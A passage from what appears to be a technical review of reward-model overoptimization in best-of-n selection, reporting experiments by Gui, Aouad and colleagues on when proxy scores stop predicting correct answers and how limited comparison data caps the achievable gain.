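| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
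| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

Even with Eurus, the one statistically clear case of overoptimization, results improve for only one extra draw. For the last four reward models in the table, the best n is 1, which means not using the reward model to choose programs at all. One of these four has 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent this.

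On the six combinations, limiting n raised the share of correct programs in the held-out half by 0.092 on average. The gain remained statistically clear for four of them after correcting for the number of combinations tested. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.0085, nearly all of it from these six. A softened version of best-of-n, tuned on the same data, did about as well, with average gains of 0.092 on the six and 0.0068 on all 65.

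The procedure also worked on a proxy known to be bad. Gui and colleagues included a rule that scores longer answers higher, and the top eighth of answers under that rule was worse than the pool's average on all five tasks.

#### Rank accuracy did almost as well

Splitting the prompts in two gave 130 tests, and in nine of them the limit chosen on one half clearly helped on the other. Gui and colleagues measured how well different statistics from the first half predicted these nine, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen test where the limit helped looks riskier by that statistic than a randomly chosen test where it did not. The area was 0.983 for the average at the top of the ranking and 0.972 for rank accuracy, a difference well within the uncertainty. For the spread of the highest scores it was 0.355, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

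Rank accuracy did well because the six reward models with a bad top end also ranked ordinary programs poorly, all with accuracies below 0.54. Low accuracy is therefore a useful warning that is easy to obtain. High accuracy is less reassuring, since a proxy with an accuracy of 0.828 still declined severely in the simulation described earlier.

The dataset can show only declines that begin by n = 32, so some of the 59 other combinations may decline later. Its reward models and language models date from 2024 or earlier, and the share of failures may differ for current ones.

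### A decline caused by the input format

Gui and colleagues ran a second experiment with larger pools. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 grade-school problems. Four reward models scored the same answers twice, once with the question and once without it. Only one of the 16 resulting curves had a statistically clear decline.

That curve came from the reward model Tulu-3 8B, which scored answers to the competition problems without seeing the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 0.060 by n = 256. The top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average. When the same reward model saw the questions, the top-scoring 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average, and the curve had no clear decline. Since the answers were identical, the change must have come from the scoring.

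The missing question was only part of the cause. When Gui and colleagues replaced each question with a note that it had been omitted, the top 1% were again better than average, by 4.9 points, and the decline was no longer statistically clear. The answer-only version had also presented the answer as if a user had written it, which may have contributed to the decline. Developers should therefore test a reward model with the exact input format it will receive in use.

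None of the curves for grade-school problems declined clearly. Yu and colleagues found a substantial decline on such problems, but they used a different reward model and language model, and let n reach 512. A result for one reward model on a task does not carry over to another reward model.

### How the amount of training data limits the gain

Even without a decline, a proxy can stop yielding improvements because its training data contained too little information. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit for this case. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and that a developer learns about them only through M comparisons between pairs of answers. If selection may move at most K nats from the original model (K here is a KL budget, no longer the pool size), the gain in true reward is at most

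σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first limit, σ√(2K), is what a perfect scorer would gain by exponential reweighting under the Gaussian formula. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so the gain cannot exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws. Aouad and colleagues construct proxies that come within a constant factor of the bound, so the best gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}. More data therefore improves the gain slowly, since increasing M from a thousand to a million raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

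To test how the gain depends on M, they trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by the 70-billion-parameter gold model and recorded the highest gain for each proxy. When the labels always followed the gold scores, a linear function of √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in the highest gain. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, it explained about 95–96%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) (99.0% against 99.2%), while √M explained only 80%. The gain therefore clearly grows very slowly with M, but the exact form of the relationship is less certain.

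The good fit concerns only the height of each peak, not the shape of the curve for a given proxy, so it does not mean that the rewards are jointly Gaussian. The gold scores for the four prompts described earlier also had skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, whereas a normal distribution has zero skewness.

Even if true rewards are normal, a proxy trained on comparisons need not be jointly Gaussian with them. If the proxy is the best estimate of each answer's true reward given the comparisons, every answer that never appeared in a comparison gets the same score, the overall mean, which could not happen with a normal proxy. If the proxy is instead the share of comparisons that an answer wins, it always lies between 0 and 1, and with many noise-free comparisons it approaches the answer's quantile, which is uniformly distributed. A neural reward model generalizes to new answers and so gives them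 different scores, but nothing in its training makes its errors normal or keeps their spread constant.

These departures from joint normality do not by themselves cause a decline. If the proxy is the best estimate given the comparisons, outputs with proxy reward u have an average true reward of u, so the conditional mean curve always rises. In this theory, true reward levels off once K exceeds what the data can support but never falls, so a shortage of comparisons can explain a ceiling on the gain. A decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured also requires the trained reward model to differ from the best estimate, for example by giving high scores to kinds of answers that its training data rarely covered.
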